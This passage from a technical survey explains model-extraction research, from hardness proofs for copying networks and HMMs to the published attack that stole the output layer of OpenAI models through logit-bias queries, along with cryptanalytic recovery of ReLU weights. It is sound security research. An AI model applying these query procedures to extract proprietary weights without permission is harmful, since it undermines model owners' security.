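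These proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round them. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, a September 2026 preprint, Kim and Lee report recovering key material from a protected AES network in four common number formats, including the 64-bit format that scientific software uses. They propose an extra step that blocks their attack, but it remains open whether the whole construction can be proved secure in finite precision. The 2022 theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't guarantee that a lifted network would stay secure on a computer.

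### What the hardness covers

As with Alice's decryption function in the first section, the hardness holds for typical keys, so an efficient attacker fails on almost every network in the family. The owner can publish the architecture and the rule that turns the key into weights, because the attacker in the game already knows both.

However, the family consists of networks deliberately built around a key. Training on a PRF's outputs would not produce one. According to Shamir, researchers have repeatedly tried to train networks to imitate AES from examples of its inputs and outputs, but the networks memorised the examples and failed on new inputs. Valiant's observation predicts this, because a training method that succeeded would be a learner that breaks the cipher. Whether networks trained on ordinary data resemble this family is a separate question.

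### Between one hidden layer and six

Between these six-layer networks and the one-hidden-layer networks that Chen and colleagues' 2021 algorithm copies, much less is known about what queries can do for arbitrary networks:

| Hidden layers | Approximate copying of all networks through queries |
|---|---|
| 1 | Polynomial time |
| 2 to 4 | Open |
| 5 | Hard if a less tested PRF candidate is secure |
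| 6 | Hard under DDH |
| Some larger constant | Hard under LWE |

The five-layer entry uses a candidate pseudorandom function that Boneh and colleagues proposed in 2018, which needs only three layers of gates. Some of these gates count their inputs modulo a small number. A single ReLU layer can do this with a zigzag function of the sum, so the lift gives five hidden layers. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* notes that the assumptions behind this candidate are less widely believed.

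This approach can't get below five hidden layers using threshold gates. Krause and Lucks proved that two layers of threshold gates with weights of moderate size never form a PRF, because an efficient algorithm can always distinguish their outputs from random. Whether three layers can form one is a long-standing open question in circuit complexity. If they can, the result for five hidden layers would rest on firmer grounds than the 2018 candidate provides.

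A lift that adds fewer layers would also narrow the gap. The previous section's lift for LWR functions adds only one hidden layer, but it doesn't control the output where many inputs fall on a slope at once. Random Gaussian inputs practically never land there, so this doesn't matter for a proof about random examples. But an attacker with queries can choose such points, and the proof doesn't rule out that the replies reveal the key.

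## Generative models seen only through samples

In every attack described so far, the attacker could choose the target's inputs or at least see them. With a generative model, the attacker may be able to do neither, because the model turns hidden random bits into an output, such as a sentence or an image, and the attacker sees only independent outputs.

The target is now a probability distribution, and the copy must be close to it in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outputs. If the distance is 0.02, someone guessing from a single output whether the original or the copy produced it will be right at most 51 percent of the time.

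### Samplers and evaluators

The copy can take two forms. A sampler produces new outputs, while an evaluator takes an output and returns its probability. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994), in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, introduced this distinction and showed that a sampler can be easy to learn where an evaluator is not. (They used a stricter measure of error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is small only if the total variation distance is small too.)

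Kearns and colleagues give the example of a circuit in which each output bit is the OR of at most k hidden random bits. An attacker can reconstruct it by counting how often the gates output 0. A gate outputs 0 only when all its inputs are 0, so a gate that outputs 0 in a quarter of the samples has two inputs. If two such gates are both 0 in an eighth of the samples, they have three distinct inputs between them, so they share one. Kearns and colleagues prove that counts for small groups of gates determine the whole circuit, except for the names of the hidden bits. For any fixed k, the attack takes polynomial time and produces a sampler that matches the circuit's output distribution exactly.

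Yet computing the probability of a given output is intractable, even when the circuit is known and k is only 3. Suppose that for every pair of hidden bits x_i and x_j, the circuit has another hidden bit z and outputs both z and (z OR x_i OR x_j). If the first output is 0 and the second is 1, then x_i OR x_j must be true. If both are 1, x_i and x_j can take any values. An output string can therefore impose any list of such conditions, and its probability is proportional to the number of ways to satisfy them all. Counting these is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

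Even when the owner can compute probabilities easily, the attacker may be able to learn only a sampler. In another example from the same paper, the generator has two secret primes with product N. With probability r it prints a random square modulo N, and otherwise it prints a random non-square of a kind that no known efficient method can distinguish from squares without the primes. An evaluator would have to make this distinction unless r = 1/2. But a thief can copy the generator without learning which outputs are squares, by picking a stored output at random, multiplying it by a fresh random square and printing the result. This works because the multiplication turns squares into squares and non-squares into non-squares. The total variation distance between the copy and the original is the difference between the copy's proportion of squares and r. With 10,000 stored outputs, this difference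 is at most 0.01 about 95 percent of the time.

*Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (Naor, 1996) gives a class of distributions for which attackers can efficiently learn an evaluator but not a sampler. For example, suppose a generator prints its public key, a random n-bit message and that message's only valid digital signature. Anyone who has seen the key can check a signature and so compute the probability of that message and signature, which is 2^−n if the signature is valid and 0 if it isn't. A sampler would have to forge signatures on new messages, which a secure signature scheme makes infeasible.

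### Generators that print a function

If one-way functions exist, some generators are hard to copy in either form. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a generator that prints a random n-bit string x followed by f(x), where f is a pseudorandom function with n-bit outputs. If an attacker could learn a sampler at total variation distance 0.9 from the original, a very poor copy, it would still have to print a correct pair with a new x about 10 percent of the time, because the original always prints correct pairs and almost never repeats an x the attacker has seen.

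A player could use this attacker to win the distinguishing game of the previous section. The player gives the attacker pairs obtained from the referee and then checks a new pair that the copy prints. If the referee is using a truly random function, that pair is correct with probability 2^−n, compared with about 10 percent for the pseudorandom function.

If f outputs a single bit, the argument still holds for evaluators. The attacker can predict f(x) by checking whether the evaluator assigns higher probability to x followed by 0 or x followed by 1. For an evaluator at distance ε, this prediction is wrong on at most a fraction 2ε of inputs. Learning an evaluator is therefore at least as hard as learning f from random examples.

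A sampler doesn't give such predictions, because the attacker can't choose which x it prints. Anyone can generate random examples of Alice's decryption function from the public N, as the eavesdropper did in the first section. This procedure is a perfect sampler, but no efficient attacker can learn the function itself if the code is secure.

*Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (Xiao, 2010) proved that such classes exist under standard cryptographic assumptions, even for uniformly random inputs. But if an attacker could learn samplers for all polynomial-size generators, every polynomial-size function would also be learnable from random examples, provided some efficient program generates the inputs. The attacker would first learn a circuit that prints labelled examples. To predict the label of x, they would look for random bits that make the circuit print x, then read the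 label printed with it. This means running the circuit backwards, which Xiao shows would be possible with a learner that could copy every generator.

### A parity inside a hidden Markov model

Much simpler generators can also be hard to copy. A hidden Markov model (HMM) moves at random between a fixed set of hidden states and outputs a symbol at each step. The current state determines the probabilities of the symbol and the next state. Biologists use HMMs to analyse genetic sequences, and engineers have long used them to recognise speech.

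Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, describe an HMM with four states that prints random examples of a noisy parity, adapting a construction by Kearns and colleagues. Each state records the last bit printed and the parity so far of the bits in the secret subset. The next bit is always a fair coin flip, but its effect on the parity depends on whether its position belongs to the subset:

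| Parity so far | Next state if the position is in the subset | Next state if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, parity 0) or (1, parity 1) | (0, parity 0) or (1, parity 0) |
| 1 | (0, parity 1) or (1, parity 0) | (0, parity 1) or (1, parity 1) |

After n bits, the model outputs the parity, flipped with a probability of, say, 10 percent. If the subset consists of positions 1 and 3 and the first three bits are 1, 0 and 1, the running parity after each bit is 1, 1 and 0, and the final bit is 0 with probability 90 percent. The transition rule varies from step to step. If it were fixed, the state would also need to record the position, which takes about 4n states.

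Each output is exactly one random example for learning parity with noise (LPN). If an efficient attacker could copy these HMMs, we could solve LPN as follows:

1. Give the attacker the LPN examples as if an HMM had printed them. The attacker returns an HMM close to the hidden one.
2. Use this HMM as an evaluator. Its probabilities are easy to compute by keeping a running total for each hidden state and updating the totals after every symbol.
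3. Predict the parity of x by checking which final bit is more probable. At total variation distance 0.01, the prediction is wrong on at most 2.5 percent of inputs.
4. Recover the subset from these predictions with the majority-vote attack on noisy parities from the first section.

The attacker can't find the subset by looking for correlations among a few output bits. If the subset contains 50 positions, any 50 of the 51 relevant bits (those 50 and the final one) are independent coin flips. An attacker who could choose the first n bits and have the model continue would avoid this problem.

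The argument covers attackers who return an HMM or any other evaluator. It doesn't rule out an attacker who returns a sampler in some other form, because a program that generates more noisy examples doesn't by itself reveal the subset.

### HMMs that can be copied from samples

Mossel and Roch also show that the parity HMM is difficult because its matrix of transition probabilities has no inverse. In the table above, the next state depends on the current parity but not on the last bit printed, so the 4 × 4 matrix has only two different rows and its determinant is zero. They prove that an attacker can copy an HMM to within any total variation distance ε in polynomial time if all its matrices have determinants of at least 1/n^c in absolute value, for some constant c, and no state is too rare. The theorem assumes a fixed number of states and equally many symbols.

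The attack, based on earlier work by Chang, uses three outputs that are independent of one another once we know a particular hidden state. From samples, the attacker estimates two matrices. M contains the probabilities of each value of the second output given the first, and M_c contains the probabilities that the second output has that value and the third output is the symbol c. They satisfy

M_c · M⁻¹ = A · D_c · A⁻¹

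Here A gives the probability of each hidden state given the first output, and D_c is a diagonal matrix with the probability that each hidden state leads to c. The attacker knows the left-hand side, whose eigenvectors are the columns of A, up to order and scale. The attacker can recover the transition probabilities by repeating this along the sequence. For the parity HMM, M⁻¹ doesn't exist.

A model can also be hard to learn when its determinants are small but not zero. Suppose the parity HMM for n = 100 is changed so that, at every step, it keeps its current state with an extra probability of 10^−10 instead of following the usual rule. The determinants are no longer zero, but the change affects only about one output in 10^8. An attacker with far fewer than 10^8 samples can't distinguish this model from the original parity HMM. So if LPN is hard, the running time has to increase as the determinants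 shrink.

This obstacle disappears when there are only two hidden states. If a 2 × 2 transition matrix has determinant zero, its rows are equal, so the next state doesn't depend on the current one and the model splits into independent parts. Mossel and Roch cite a 2001 algorithm that copies all two-state models in polynomial time.

Many useful HMMs have more hidden states than symbols, so their matrices can't all be invertible. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, list several other conditions that make learning from samples feasible:

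- If small random changes have been made to the transition and output probabilities, polynomial-time algorithms exist.
- If different beliefs about the hidden state lead to noticeably different predictions for the next few symbols, a quasi-polynomial algorithm exists. The parity HMM violates this condition because the running parity has no effect on the output until the end.
- Efficient algorithms also exist if each state leads to only a few others, the transition matrix is far from singular, and the model rarely returns to a state after a few steps.

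### Gaussian noise through a ReLU network

Many image generators feed Gaussian noise into a neural network and return the output. If the network has no hidden layer and each output coordinate is a single ReLU unit, attackers can learn the distribution efficiently from samples. Chen, Li and Li (2022) show in *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard* that adding one hidden layer is enough to prevent efficient learning by statistical-query algorithms, which use only averages over the samples.

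The proof uses a d-dimensional distribution that is non-Gaussian in one hidden direction and ordinary Gaussian noise in all others. Along the hidden direction, its low moments (averages of powers) are almost the same as a Gaussian's. For example, a variable that is 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each has the same first five moments as a standard Gaussian, although it takes only three values. To find the hidden direction from averages of products of coordinates, an attacker would have to consider products of six coordinates, and with 1,000 coordinates there are more than 10^15 of these. If m moments match, every statistical-query algorithm must make d^Ω(m) queries, where Ω(m) means at least a constant times m.

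A ReLU network can approximate such a variable by passing one noise coordinate through a staircase function, but the steps would have to be nearly vertical. Chen, Li and Li use a differential equation to make the slopes gentler while keeping the moments fixed. The resulting network has O(m) units and weights of at most m^O(m), which stay polynomial in d if m is about log d/log log d. Rotating the space mixes the hidden coordinate into all the outputs, and each output still needs only one hidden layer.

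Any statistical-query algorithm that gets within a certain constant total variation distance of every such generator therefore needs either d^Ω(log d/log log d) queries or extremely precise replies. This number of queries grows faster than any polynomial in d, but the exponent grows slowly, and log d/log log d is still below 5 when d is a million. The bound doesn't apply to algorithms that examine individual samples. Chen, Li and Li report that earlier hardness results for random examples, which cover all efficient algorithms under cryptographic assumptions, carry over to generators with two hidden layers and polynomially many units per output.

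### Mixtures of Gaussians

A mixture of Gaussians picks one of g bell-shaped distributions at random and outputs a point drawn from it. Learning an evaluator, which here returns a probability density, takes polynomially many samples, but the running time of every known general algorithm has an exponent of at least g, so these algorithms run in polynomial time only if g is constant.

Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, gave the first evidence that no efficient algorithm of any kind can learn all larger mixtures. They defined a version of learning with errors (LWE) with real numbers. Each example consists of a Gaussian point y and the number

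z = γ · (y·w) + noise, modulo 1

where w is a secret direction of length 1 and γ is a known number. If we keep only the examples with z close to 0, then y·w must be close to a multiple of 1/γ. The points therefore lie in thin parallel layers, which the paper calls Gaussian pancakes, and each layer is one component of a mixture. In directions perpendicular to w, the points look like ordinary Gaussian noise.

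Almost all points drawn from an ordinary Gaussian fall between the layers, where the mixture's density is close to zero. Even an evaluator at total variation distance 0.1 could therefore distinguish the mixture from Gaussian noise. The components barely overlap, so overlap doesn't explain the difficulty.

Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures*, found a simple way to turn ordinary LWE examples into continuous ones. An LWE example consists of a list a of whole numbers modulo q and a noisy value of a·s modulo q, where s is a secret list of whole numbers. They blur a slightly so that it varies continuously, then divide everything by q. They then add a random whole number to each coordinate of a/q, choosing these numbers so that the coordinates follow a bell curve. Since s contains only whole numbers, this changes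 the inner product with s by a whole number, which disappears modulo 1.

After rescaling, γ is proportional to the length of s, so a shorter secret gives fewer layers. A secret with n entries of +1 or −1 has length √n, but one with only k nonzero entries has length √k. Gupte and colleagues prove that LWE with such sparse secrets is still hard, which reduces the number of components needed:

| Components in n dimensions | Algorithms covered | Assumption |
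|---|---|---|
| Any number that grows with n | Statistical-query only | None |
| About √n | All efficient algorithms | Certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers |
| n^ε, for any constant ε > 0 | All efficient algorithms | LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm |
| About (log n)^(1+ε), for any constant ε > 0 | All efficient algorithms | LWE is hard even for algorithms with nearly exponential running time |

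These bounds also apply to ReLU generators. A network with one hidden layer can produce the pancakes almost exactly, using a steep staircase function to choose the pancake and a second noise coordinate to give it thickness. The staircase needs about two units per pancake. Therefore, under the assumption in the last row, no efficient attacker can learn an evaluator for every one-hidden-layer generator with somewhat more than log n units per output. This network is larger than the one Chen, Li and Li use, but the bound is not limited to statistical-query algorithms.

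The pancake construction can't be used to prove hardness for mixtures with many fewer components. Bruna and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the secret direction from the covariance of the samples in time exponential in γ², which is polynomial in n when γ is about √(log n). At that γ, the samples fall in roughly log n layers, because a polynomial number of samples reaches only about √(log n) from the centre in any one direction. It remains open whether an algorithm that examines individual samples can learn every mixture in polynomial time when the number of components is between a constant and about log n.

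## Language models that continue a text the attacker chooses

A chatbot's customers get more than independent samples, because they can write the beginning of a text for the model to continue. Learning theorists call this a conditional query. The attacker supplies the first t symbols, called the history, and receives a random continuation, called the future, sampled from the model's distribution given that history. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) introduced these queries as a way to copy hidden Markov models (HMMs). It also studied a stronger query, in which the attacker supplies both a history and a future and receives the exact probability of that future given the history.

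Conditional queries make the noisy-parity HMM easy to copy, although copying it from samples alone would require solving the learning parity with noise problem. The attacker supplies the first n bits, with a 1 in position i and 0s elsewhere, and the model generates the last bit. If the noise is 10 percent, this bit is 1 with probability 90 percent when position i belongs to the secret subset, and 10 percent when it doesn't. The model draws fresh noise each time, so the attacker can repeat the query and take a majority vote. For n = 100, querying each position 15 times takes 1,500 queries and finds the whole subset with more than 99 percent probability.

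### The rank of a sequence distribution

This trick only works for parities. The general algorithms rely on a property called rank. For sequences of T symbols, each length t gives a table with one column for every history of t symbols and one row for every future of T − t symbols. Each entry is the probability of that future given that history. The distribution has rank at most S if, for every t, all the columns can be written as weighted sums of the same S columns, with negative weights allowed.

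The table for 100-bit sequences cut in the middle has 2^50 columns. But an HMM with S hidden states has rank at most S, because once we know the current state, the history tells us nothing more about the future:

Pr[future | history] = Σ_s Pr[future | state s] · Pr[state s | history]

So every column is a weighted sum of the same S lists of probabilities, one per state. In the parity HMM, the future depends on the history only through the running parity, so the table has only two different columns and its rank is 2, even though the model has about four states for each position in the sequence. Kakade and colleagues note that the rank can be far smaller than the number of states, so an algorithm for low-rank distributions covers much more than small HMMs.

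If the attacker can obtain exact probabilities, an algorithm by Kakade and colleagues can copy any low-rank distribution over bits in polynomial time. It extends Angluin's algorithm for finite automata by looking for histories whose replies are not a weighted sum of those already in the table, rather than histories whose replies are simply new. The attacker builds a provisional copy from the table and checks its probabilities on random texts from the model. Any mistake leads to a new history and a new future that raise the table's rank by one. This can happen at most S times for each length, so the attacker needs at most S·T corrections.

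If the attacker sees only sampled continuations, every entry in the table is slightly wrong, and the sampling error hides small differences between columns. Kakade and colleagues therefore required high fidelity, which means that after a suitable rescaling, the table's smallest nonzero eigenvalue is large enough to measure with polynomially many samples. The parity HMM with 10 percent noise has a fidelity of at least 0.32, and the invertible HMMs that Mossel and Roch copied from samples qualify too. But some HMMs have exponentially small fidelity, and Kakade and colleagues left open whether an attacker could copy those.

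### A few histories that express all the others

In 2024 Liu and Moitra removed the fidelity condition. Their algorithm can copy any distribution of rank S over sequences of length T, using only sampled continuations of histories the attacker chooses. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in S, T, 1/η and the alphabet size O. With probability at least 1 − η, the copy is within total variation distance η of the original. The attacker can then generate any number of texts from the copy without further queries.

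The attacker first has to choose S histories well. Suppose the model has one bit left to print, and the attacker has chosen two histories after which that bit is 1 with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51. A third history with probability 0.90 is then −39 times the first plus 40 times the second. If both estimates are off by 0.001, the combination can be off by 0.079. If the chosen histories instead have probabilities 0.10 and 0.90, every probability in between is a combination of the two with weights between 0 and 1, so the errors don't grow.

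A barycentric spanner is a set of histories that can express every other history as a linear combination with weights between −1 and 1. One always exists, because the S histories whose columns span the largest possible volume form one. If another column needed a weight of 3 on one of these columns, swapping it in for that one would triple the volume, so no column can need a weight above 1 in absolute value.

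The attacker can't write down the whole table to find this set, so Liu and Moitra sample polynomially many histories and futures and work with that part of the table. They estimate the probability of a long future by estimating the probability of each symbol in turn and multiplying the results. Weighted combinations of the chosen histories can approximate nearly all the histories that the model is likely to produce, with small errors and with weights below a fixed constant.

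### Stopping errors from compounding

To generate a text, the copy keeps a list of weights that express the text so far in terms of the chosen histories of the same length. For each new symbol, it does the following:

1. Add up the next-symbol probabilities of the chosen histories, each multiplied by its weight, and draw a symbol from the result.
2. Multiply each weight by the probability of the drawn symbol after that history, and divide by the symbol's overall probability from step 1.
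3. The histories are now one symbol longer, so express them in terms of the chosen histories of the new length.

Step 3 uses estimates, and the weights and errors can grow with each symbol. If the error doubled every time, an initial error of 10^−12 would exceed 1 after 40 symbols.

One remedy would be to replace the current prediction, after each symbol, with the nearest one that has small weights, but this can double the error. If the current prediction is 0.01 from the true distribution, which itself has small weights, then the nearest prediction with small weights is at most 0.01 from the current one, and so may be 0.02 from the truth.

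Liu and Moitra avoid this by measuring nearness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to an outcome. If w is the current prediction and z* is the permitted distribution with the smallest divergence KL(z*‖w), then every permitted distribution z satisfies

KL(z‖z*) ≤ KL(z‖w)

Since the true distribution is almost exactly one of the permitted ones, the replacement can't make the error worse. Each symbol then adds only a small error, and the total grows in proportion to the length of the text. The copy has to solve an optimisation problem for every symbol it generates, but the problem is convex, so efficient methods exist.

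### Real language models and low rank

Repeating text is enough to give a model a very high rank. If a model repeats any 40-bit prompt, each of the 2^40 prompts has its own continuation, so no column of the table is a weighted sum of the others. The rank is about a trillion, which means Liu and Moitra's theorem doesn't give a practical attack, even though such a model is trivial to copy.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, therefore measured the rank of the logits instead. Logits are the scores a model gives to all possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). A softmax turns them into probabilities, and up to a constant they are the logarithms of those probabilities. Each entry in this version of the table is the logit of one token after a history and some further text. If the repeating model makes occasional errors,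 so that its logits are finite, the logit of each bit depends only on the matching bit of the prompt. The 40 bits of the prompt then determine all the logits linearly, and the logit rank is 40.

Golowich and colleagues found that low-rank tables approximated the logits of a range of openly available language models well, and that the approximation didn't get worse as they added more histories and futures. This structure was absent at the start of training but emerged early. They used it to continue a prompt without showing that prompt to the model. They expressed the prompt as a weighted sum of nonsensical prompts, queried the model on those, and combined the resulting logits with the same weights.

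Two months later, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for copying models with approximately low logit rank. The algorithm needs queries that return the logits of all next tokens after any text the attacker chooses. Samples alone would not be enough, because even a model with logit rank 2 can generate noisy parities.

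The theorem doesn't yet cover the models Golowich and colleagues measured. It requires the average error of the best rank-d approximation to fall as 1/d^C for some large constant C. On OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, the error fell only as about 1/d^0.1 for ranks between 5 and 500. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in rank only halves the error. But a simplified version of the algorithm produced readable text when they ran it on a very small model trained on children's stories. With rank 4,000, one generated story began "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house".

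### A cipher after the prompt

Neither theorem covers a model that computes a pseudorandom function (PRF) of its prompt. For example, Kearns and colleagues describe a generator that prints a random string x followed by a PRF of x. If the PRF is a block cipher with 128-bit inputs, such as AES, each x has a different encryption, so the rank is 2^128.

A high logit rank doesn't protect a model by itself, since the repeating model has one and can still be stolen. The encrypting model is safe because conditional queries reveal no more than queries to the cipher. If the attacker supplies part of x, anyone with access to the cipher can do what the model does, which is to fill in the rest at random and append the encryption. The proof that no efficient attacker can copy this generator from samples therefore extends to conditional queries. Logits don't help either, because anyone who knows the encryption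 can work them out. If the PRF is secure, the model's logit rank can't be low enough for the second theorem to apply.

Both theorems measure the copy's error over complete texts that the model writes without a prompt. If a general-purpose model used the cipher in only one text in a million, a copy that got all those texts wrong could still be within a millionth of the original. The theorem about logits requires low rank only on average over the model's unprompted texts, so it might apply to this model, but the copy would lack the cipher. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that a stolen copy is accurate on prompts that customers write but the model would almost never produce.

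### The output layer of production models

For production language models, attackers have recovered one component almost exactly. The last step of such a model multiplies a list of h internal numbers, the hidden state, by a matrix W to get one logit for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. Usually h, the model's width, is much smaller than l. LLaMA 7B, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this difference to steal W:

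1. Send more than h different prompts and collect the full list of logits for each.
2. Compute the rank of the collected lists. Every list is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, so the rank can't exceed h, and in practice it almost always equals h. Because of rounding errors, the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each direction.
3. Factor the collected lists to obtain W·G, where G is an unknown invertible h × h matrix.

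This uses a different low-rank property from the one Golowich and colleagues measured. The shape of W limits the rank of the logits for a single next token. Their table covers longer continuations, and they show that its low rank doesn't follow from the shape of W.

No interface returned all the logits, but OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens, which brings them into the top five along with the token that was already most likely. The softmax shifts all five log-probabilities by the same amount, so the difference between a biased token's log-probability and the unbiased token's, minus B, is the difference between their original logits. Each query therefore reveals four logits relative to the unbiased token's. To find only the width h, the attacker needs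 the logits of slightly more than h tokens for each of about h prompts, so a model of width 2,048 takes about 2,048 · 2,048/4, or roughly a million, queries.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
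| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. For the two layers copied in full, the typical error per weight was below 0.0007 after correcting for G, compared with about 0.02 for a random matrix. But the output layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, it has about 131 million weights, or 2 percent of the total.

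### What providers changed

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. Finlayson, Swayamdipta and Ren, who had found the same weakness independently, argued in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) that providers did not need to change anything. Each model's logits occupy a distinct subspace, which customers can use as a signature to check whether a provider has replaced or updated a model.

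Hiding the log-probabilities doesn't stop the attack if customers can still set biases. The attacker can search for the smallest bias that makes a token the most likely one, which reveals how far its logit is below the top logit. The best version that Carlini and colleagues tested needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the attack that also used log-probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's interface as still offering biases and the log-probability of the most likely token, which is enough for this kind of search.

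In April 2026, *What do your logits know?* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models returned scores for the 20 most likely tokens. Without biases, these lists are too short to recover W in this way, because each new prompt adds a hidden state with h unknown numbers and the reply gives only 20 scores. But the lists can describe the model's behaviour on a given prompt very well. According to *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026), the uncertainty about the next-token distribution is exactly the probability that the list leaves out. If the 20 tokens have a total probability of 97 percent, any two distributions that fit the reply are at most 0.03 apart in total variation distance.

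An attacker can also determine the number format of the logits from 20 log-probabilities. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2026) searched for a constant that, when added to all 20 values, turns them into numbers that a given format can represent. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

### Beyond the output layer

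Queries cannot determine W exactly, because rotating the hidden state and applying the opposite rotation to W leaves every logit the same. But many models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last step. This gives the attacker more information, because the possible hidden states then lie on a sphere, which W turns into an ellipsoid. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) fitted this ellipsoid for a toy model of width 64 and recovered W up to a rotation.

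If the owner stores each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, an attacker might be able to recover even the rotation, because very few versions of W would contain only the permitted values. Carlini and colleagues note that finding the right version is NP-hard in general and resembles the problems behind lattice cryptography, although it may be easier for the matrices of real models.

They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because those layers are nonlinear. Khilar argues that the replies don't determine most of the weights in those layers anyway. In the toy model, the inputs to an earlier layer varied in only 8 of 64 dimensions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one of that layer's matrices could change without affecting any output. This matters only to a thief who wants the original weights rather than a model that gives the same outputs.

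Theorists have made some progress on attention, the component that lets a language model combine information from different positions in a text. An attention head outputs a weighted average over the positions, with weights from a softmax. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gives what it describes as the first provable method for recovering the parameters of a single head, using very short inputs to isolate the softmax. With two input vectors, for example, the attacker can work out from the output how the head divides its weight between them, and the log-odds of that division are linear in the unknown parameters, as in logistic regression. But the attacker must be able to choose the input vectors freely, and a production model accepts only tokens.

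## Trained deep ReLU networks under parameter-recovery attacks

Cryptographers have extended the search for critical points to networks with many hidden layers. Their attacks lack the guarantees of the theorems on one and two hidden layers, but they work on trained networks. With exact numerical outputs, an attacker can recover a small trained network almost perfectly within hours. From labels alone, researchers have recovered fully connected networks (in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer) with up to six hidden layers of 16 units, using about 100 billion queries.

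### One layer at a time

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats a network as a cipher whose secret key is its weights. The attack recovers the first hidden layer, which lets the attacker compute that layer's outputs for any input. It then attacks the remaining layers as a smaller network that takes those outputs as its input, and repeats this until no layers are left.

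To recover a layer, the attacker first collects critical points along random lines. At each critical point x, the attacker compares the output with the outputs a small step ε to either side, in some direction Δ:

f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x) = ε · g · |a·FΔ|

The linear terms cancel, leaving only the contribution of the unit that switches at x. Here a is that unit's weight vector. The attacker already knows F, the linear function that the earlier layers compute near x, but not the number g, which depends on the later layers and is the same for every direction.

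Suppose the unit's inputs are two outputs of the previous layer, with weights 3 and −1. Changing only the first output gives a result proportional to 3, changing only the second gives one proportional to 1, and changing both by the same amount gives one proportional to |3 − 1| = 2. Since 2 isn't 3 + 1, the weights must have opposite signs, so they are proportional to either (3, −1) or (−3, 1).

If a unit in the previous layer is inactive near x, the attacker cannot recover the weight on its output from this measurement. The attacker therefore combines measurements at several critical points of the unit whose weights are being recovered. Some critical points belong to deeper layers, but the boundaries of deeper units bend in the current layer's input space. Different points on them usually give different weight vectors, so the attacker keeps the vectors that recur.

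Using this method, Carlini and colleagues copied a digit classifier with 128 hidden units and about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, with three million queries. For inputs between 0 and 1, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 4·10^−8. The deepest network they extracted had three hidden layers, with 20, 10 and 10 units.

### The missing signs

The absolute value in the formula is the same for a and −a, so the attacker can't tell a unit's sign, meaning the side of its boundary on which it is active. As with two hidden layers, the attacker has to determine the signs before removing the layer. In the general case, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs in a layer, which is about a million combinations for 20 units but about 10^77 for 256.

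In 2023, Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with three polynomial-time methods in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. The simplest solves a system of linear equations. Near any input x, the slope of the output in direction Δ is a sum over the units of the current layer:

slope = c_1·(a_1·FΔ) + … + c_n·(a_n·FΔ)

The attacker measures the slope in many directions and solves for all the unknown c_i at once. If unit i is inactive at x, it passes nothing on, so c_i is zero. If c_i isn't zero, unit i is active at x, and the attacker already knows which side of the unit's boundary x is on.

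Recovering a layer's weights from queries near an input x usually works only in the first few layers. If 128 of the 256 units in the previous layer are active near x, the attacker can change the current layer's inputs in at most 128 independent ways. That gives at most 128 independent equations for each unit's 256 unknown weights.

For most layers, Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore use a statistical method, the neuron wiggle. From a critical point of the target unit, the attacker takes a small step that changes the unit's input as much as possible, then returns to the critical point and takes the opposite step. The target unit affects the output only on its active side, so the step toward that side should usually change the output more.

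But the other units also respond. In a network with one output, suppose the other units change the output by N for a step towards the target unit's active side and by −N for the opposite step, and the target unit adds T on its active side. The attacker compares the sizes of N + T and N, and is right if N and T have the same sign or if T is more than twice as large as N. If the signs agree half the time and T is large enough at a fifth of the critical points, the attacker is right 60 percent of the time. A majority vote over 200 independent critical points is then right more than 99 percent of the time.

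The vote is less reliable in the last hidden layer. The weights from there to the output are fixed, so if a unit's output weight is very small, T is small at every critical point. The third method uses these fixed weights to set up linear equations that give all the signs in that layer at once.

### What the CIFAR-10 experiment recovered

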